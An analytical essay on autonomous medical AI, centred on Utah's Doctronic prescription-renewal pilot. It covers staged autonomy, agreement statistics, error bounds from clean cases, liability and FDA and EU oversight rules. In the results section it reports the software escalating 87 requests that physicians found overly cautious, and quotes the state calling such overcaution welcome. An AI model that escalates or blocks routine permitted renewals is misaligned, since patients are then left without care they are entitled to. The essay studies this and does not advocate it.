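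It is fair to blame a clinician for missing a loop's error only if they had the information to notice it, the knowledge to correct it, enough time, and the authority to stop the loop. An anaesthetist at the bedside who silences a clear alarm without looking at the patient should be held responsible. A nurse supervising 14 loops does not have enough time, so the hospital that set that number should be held responsible instead. If the screen showed a plausible but false reading, responsibility lies mainly with the manufacturer or whoever failed to maintain the sensor. Even under good conditions, doctors in the sepsis simulation let 17% of the unsafe doses through, so a single miss on a busy night is weak evidence of negligence.

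Two of the 38 doctors in that simulation, both junior, had decided to stop an unsafe dose but allowed it after the nurse argued in favour of the machine's dose. They had noticed the error, but a junior doctor who faces a confident colleague and a supposedly validated system needs a senior doctor to call, and the hospital has to provide one.

The worst arrangement is an approval step that is mainly a formality. If a doctor has to approve 600 prescription renewals in five hours, each gets 30 seconds, which is too little time to read most patients' records. The doctor's signature then barely protects the patient, but it does protect the company that sells the software, which can always blame the doctor. The company also has little incentive to improve the software or to admit that the software is in effect running unsupervised.

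Clinicians who are excused from blame for harm they could not have prevented would still have to respond to alarms, report odd behaviour and refuse to supervise more loops than they can manage. These duties help address the worry that nobody at the bedside will feel responsible. Patients also need somebody to explain what happened and put it right, and a hospital can do this without claiming that the nurse on duty could have stopped it. Before the loop goes live, the hospital and the manufacturer should agree in writing which of them will answer for harm that no supervisor had a realistic chance to prevent.

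## How much autonomy the evidence supports

A hospital or company can give software autonomy in stages and require more evidence at each one. The software can start with *silent running*, in which it makes decisions on live data but nobody acts on them. It can then recommend actions for a person to approve, and later act first and have a person review every action afterwards. Eventually it can act alone within fixed limits while people check a sample of its actions.

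| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Good results on old records | Late or missing data, absurd decisions |
| Advice with approval | Silent decisions that would rarely have caused serious harm | Which advice clinicians refuse, and why |
| Action with later review | Few dangerous recommendations among those refused, and errors that staff can reverse in time | What happens when errors reach patients |
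| Action alone within limits | Patient outcomes no worse than with approval, and monitoring that would find a new fault | Rare harms |

The largest step is from approval to later review, because it turns an advisory system into a closed loop. If a physician checks the software's decisions once a week, they see an error on average three and a half days after the software makes it.

### The Utah pilot

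Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah is the clearest public attempt to go through these stages. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If everything fits its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number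 of renewals.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including the painkillers ibuprofen, naproxen and ketorolac, although Becker's Hospital Review reported at the launch that pain management drugs were excluded. Ketorolac is strong and can cause serious bleeding. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A mistake with a blood thinner can kill, even though renewing one for a stable patient is as routine as renewing a vitamin.

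Under the original plan, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They would then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals and the office's approval before it can move to the second step. The office also removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, and butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

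Counting by group is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets would provide little evidence about blood thinners. But the groups may be too broad. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, and the class for inflammation and pain contains both ketorolac and cetirizine, a hay fever tablet. If the state uses these classes as its groups, several hundred trouble-free cetirizine renewals could clear ketorolac for automatic renewal.

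### What the May results show

In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate.

| Software's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
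| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Found it overly cautious | 87 |

The 65 requests for more information may reflect gaps that the software missed, or physicians who were more cautious than most colleagues would be. Such a gap could occur with spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium to a dangerous level without symptoms. A patient taking it might feel well and answer every question honestly, but not have had a blood test for two years. A physician who asks for the test before renewing the prescription is doing what the software should have done.

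Doctronic had a second physician review the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The second physician therefore found the renewal appropriate in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

The 97% overstates agreement because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the figure but not lower it. In 6% of renewals, the first physician had doubts and the second approved. If the two were equally strict, there should be another 6% that the first approved and the second would have objected to, leaving only 85% that both would have approved. The same results therefore give 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from either of two physicians, a single physician or both.

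By the same reasoning, the two physicians would have agreed with each other about 88% of the time. This fits the claim in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. It also supports the view that much of the 9% was ordinary disagreement between doctors.

A better test would be to get the missing information in every disputed case and count how often it changed the decision. If it changed only 2 of the 65, the physicians were mostly being cautious, but if it changed 30, the software was skipping checks that mattered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in a status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements between its software and the physicians as minor to moderate at most. Neither the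 company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The ratings are reassuring, but they came from the company, and the physicians who reviewed the cases worked for it too. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

Agreement with a physician also doesn't measure patient outcomes. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention new kidney disease, the software and the physician could agree and both be wrong. Automation bias could raise agreement further, because the physicians were reviewing a recommendation instead of making a fresh decision. Doctronic could measure this effect by asking some physicians to decide before they see the software's recommendation.

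Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. With a looser setting, the software might approve most of the 87 requests that physicians thought it should not have escalated, but it would probably also approve some of the 193 that it was right to escalate. The tuned software would be a new version, so the old version's clean record would no longer fully apply. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

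### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For *n* clean cases, it is close to

3 / *n*,

so 250 clean cases leave an upper bound of 3/250, or 1.2%. In 10,000 renewals, that could still mean 120 serious errors.

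| Clean cases | Serious errors could still be as common as |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, 250 reviews count as only about 125, and the bound doubles to 2.4%. If one serious error occurs, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

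A renewal programme could not reasonably have physicians approve 30,000 cases before it automates anything, so most of the evidence about rare harm has to come after automation begins. If the software handled 10,000 renewals a month and physicians reviewed a random 10%, they would reach 30,000 reviews in two and a half years. At 5% they would need five years, but the pilot can last at most three, because Utah allows an initial 12 months and up to two 12-month extensions.

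Random samples also contain few of the most dangerous cases. If 100 of 10,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners, a 10% sample includes about 10 of them. Reviewing all 100 would add only about 90 reviews to the 1,000 in the sample. The state could therefore let the software renew low-risk drugs on its own while physicians continued to approve or check every renewal of the most dangerous drugs.

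The Doctronic agreement names measures for each phase, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but unlike later agreements, it sets no numerical pass mark. For example, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy guidance on a refill pilot by another company, Legion Health, requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. This allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of these thresholds.

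A published pass mark is better than none because officials cannot adjust it after seeing the results, but 98% may be the wrong threshold. If two physicians agree only 88% of the time, even excellent software could reach 98% agreement with reviewers only if they defer to it or ignore small differences. A sensible rule would compare the software's overall agreement with physicians to physicians' agreement with each other, and set a separate, much stricter limit on recommendations that could cause serious harm.

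### What the loop senses after a renewal

An insulin pump gets a new glucose reading within minutes of each dose, but Doctronic's software gets no comparable signal after renewing a prescription. The agreement requires the company to report user complaints and any harm of which it "becomes aware". If a patient bleeds after the software renews both apixaban and ibuprofen, the treating hospital may not know that software renewed the prescriptions, and Doctronic may never hear about the bleeding.

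A physician may not know that Doctronic has renewed a prescription they wrote, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The state's slides list better requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot, which should help if the original prescriber then sees the renewal.

The software asks about side effects again at the next renewal request, one to three months later, which provides some feedback. Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". But patients who stop the drug because of a side effect, go into hospital or die do not request another renewal, so a learning loop built on returning patients would make the drugs look safer than they are.

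The agreement also provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes once physicians check only a sample of renewals. To detect harm, reviewers would have to link renewals to hospital admissions and deaths, and compare these patients with similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients would be admitted to hospital within three months anyway, and wrong renewals add 5 admissions. Chance alone could easily move the total by 25 in either direction, so the increase would not stand out. Reviewers would therefore have to look for specific harms, such as bleeding in people taking two drugs that interact.

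The pilot is currently a control loop with a weak sensor. In its first phase, a physician checks the software's output before it reaches the pharmacy. The weak sensor would matter much more if the state removed that check.

### The argument over suspending the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started and, in a letter of 20 April, recommended suspending it immediately. The board wrote that each refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

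The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not answer the board's concern about what would come after it. The American College of Physicians' narrower request fits the evidence better. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed them to be safe and effective.

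Ordinary refills are also often less thorough than the board describes. Doctronic states in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Oskowitz told Politico that the software performs more checks than a typical visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If these claims are right, the realistic alternative to the software may be a busy doctor who glances at a list, or a patient who runs out of tablets.

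That is the core of the company's case. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting prescriptions. In Utah, all but five counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to the proposal. At launch, a renewal cost $4. But the friction Pavelle describes includes being unable to afford the drug, which an easier renewal does not fix. The state's status report also found no robust evidence of benefit yet.

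The benefit could still outweigh some errors. Suppose that among 10,000 requests, the service prevents 300 people from running out of medicine, 1% of whom would otherwise have come to serious harm. It then prevents 3 serious harms. If the software makes a seriously harmful error in 1 renewal in 5,000, it causes 2 serious harms, and patients still benefit overall. At 1 in 1,000, it causes 10, which is more than it prevents. A clean record in 250 cases is compatible with both error rates, so it can't show whether automatic renewal would help or harm patients overall.

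Oskowitz's claim that the software is "infinitely safer than a human doctor" goes far beyond the evidence. The company cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases. Both founders are among its authors. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

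In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, took a position between the board's and the company's. She thought the pilot deserved serious analysis rather than dismissal, and credited it with meaningful safeguards. According to Stanford FSI's summary, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she also objected that there was little information about performance, no plan for independent evaluation and a risk that patients would lose the preventive care they get at renewal visits. The state has since acted on the lack of independent evaluation, and Mello is now listed in its healthcare advisory group. The loss of visits is harder to fix because patients are paying to renew prescriptions without one.

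By July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, a doctor still had to approve every recommended renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The system was therefore advisory for those renewals, although news reports often described the pilot as autonomous. The initial agreement covered the 12 months to that October, and the state would have to decide whether to extend it.

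### Acne creams and other new pilots

Utah announced three more healthcare pilots on 5 October 2026. They allow August AI to renew existing prescriptions, Expect Fitness to plan pelvic floor exercises, and Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to patients who have never had them. Nolla's software scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses among eight creams and gels, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. The software is not allowed to prescribe tablets.

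How much autonomy to allow should depend more on how badly a wrong decision could harm the patient than on whether the prescription is new. Nolla starts treatments and Doctronic renews them, but Nolla's drugs are much safer than some on Doctronic's list. The likely side effects of Nolla's drugs are redness, dryness and peeling.

Physicians will review prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 every week, and at least 10% a month after that. To advance, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians and miss no "hard stops", patients it must refer to a doctor, such as those who are pregnant, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

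Missing no hard-stop cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only patients who meet a hard-stop condition test the rule. If 10 of the first 100 patients meet one and the software catches all 10, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. If 50 of 500 meet one and it catches all 50, it could still be missing up to about 6%. The company could get a much better estimate before launch by running thousands of simulated patients with these conditions through the software.

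The state also requires Nolla and Expect Fitness to report any severe adverse event or critical failure to regulators within 24 hours, and then to return every decision to full physician review. This is a sound fallback if enough physicians are available to take over. A company that had kept only enough physicians to check one prescription in ten would suddenly need ten times as many reviews.

### Who pays when the software is wrong

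Under the Doctronic agreement, Utah waives some of its enforcement powers, but patients keep their legal remedies. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the state agrees not to discipline a physician solely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. That protection is fair to someone who never saw the case, but it means the name on the prescription does not show who checked it.

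The maker should therefore be responsible for automatic decisions. Mello objected that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability, and requires them either to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI-related harm or to self-insure. According to Becker's, Doctronic already had insurance that held its software to the same standard as a physician.

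Insurance could improve safety because an insurer that expected to pay for injuries would want good evidence of rare harms and might insist on limits for dangerous drugs. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes a serious injury that costs $1 million in compensation. The average cost is then $100 per renewal. Doctronic charged $4, which would cover claims only if fewer than one renewal in 250,000 led to such a payment. However, the insurer's incentive depends on injured patients finding out that a wrong renewal caused their injury, which is unlikely if nobody follows them up.

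### What the rules require

Utah's waivers apply only to state law. States have traditionally regulated prescribing, and the FDA has regulated medical devices, but software that prescribes does not fit neatly into either category. Some experts believe that Doctronic has entered the FDA's jurisdiction, according to a wire story carried by ABC News, and the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but it could reverse that enforcement choice.

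| Rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| US law on which decision-support software counts as a device | Binding |
| FDA guidance on decision support, January 2026 | The agency's interpretation, not binding |
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Ideas for comment only |
| Utah's agreements | Binding on the parties, for a limited time |
| Bills in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere to license AI medical services | Proposed |
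| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Adopted, but duties for high-risk systems postponed |

American law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, it advises health professionals who can review the basis of each recommendation. The exemption's rationale depends on that review, so it doesn't extend to software that acts without one. The FDA's January guidance explains how the agency applies the exemption. Its guidance on closed-loop devices covers drug pumps and similar equipment, and is of little help with a program that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy.

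In its August discussion paper, which is more relevant here, the FDA suggests judging software by its activity, from informational to fully autonomous, and by the consequence of an error. With automatic renewal, Doctronic's software would be near the autonomous end for every drug, but the consequence of an error would range from trivial for vitamin E to fatal for apixaban. This approach would therefore favour a separate decision for each drug over one decision for the whole product.

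The paper also raises the idea of a competency assessment for software. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has similarly argued that AI that prescribes should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. An examination could test knowledge and judgement on thousands of cases, including rare ones that might never come up in a pilot. But it would not test what happens when patients give incomplete answers or a pharmacy database is out of date, so software that passed would still need supervised practice, as new doctors do.

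Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market. Some uncertainty is unavoidable, because few makers could collect 30,000 clean cases before release. More is reasonable if the maker measures patient outcomes after release and regulators can quickly restrict the product. If the maker learns of harm only when somebody complains, early release would expose more patients to the product without reducing the uncertainty.

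Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not require them to approve each action, so a closed loop can comply if they have a realistic chance to intervene. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, medical devices must still meet the existing European device rules, under which a notified body has approved an insulin algorithm that works without meal announcements.
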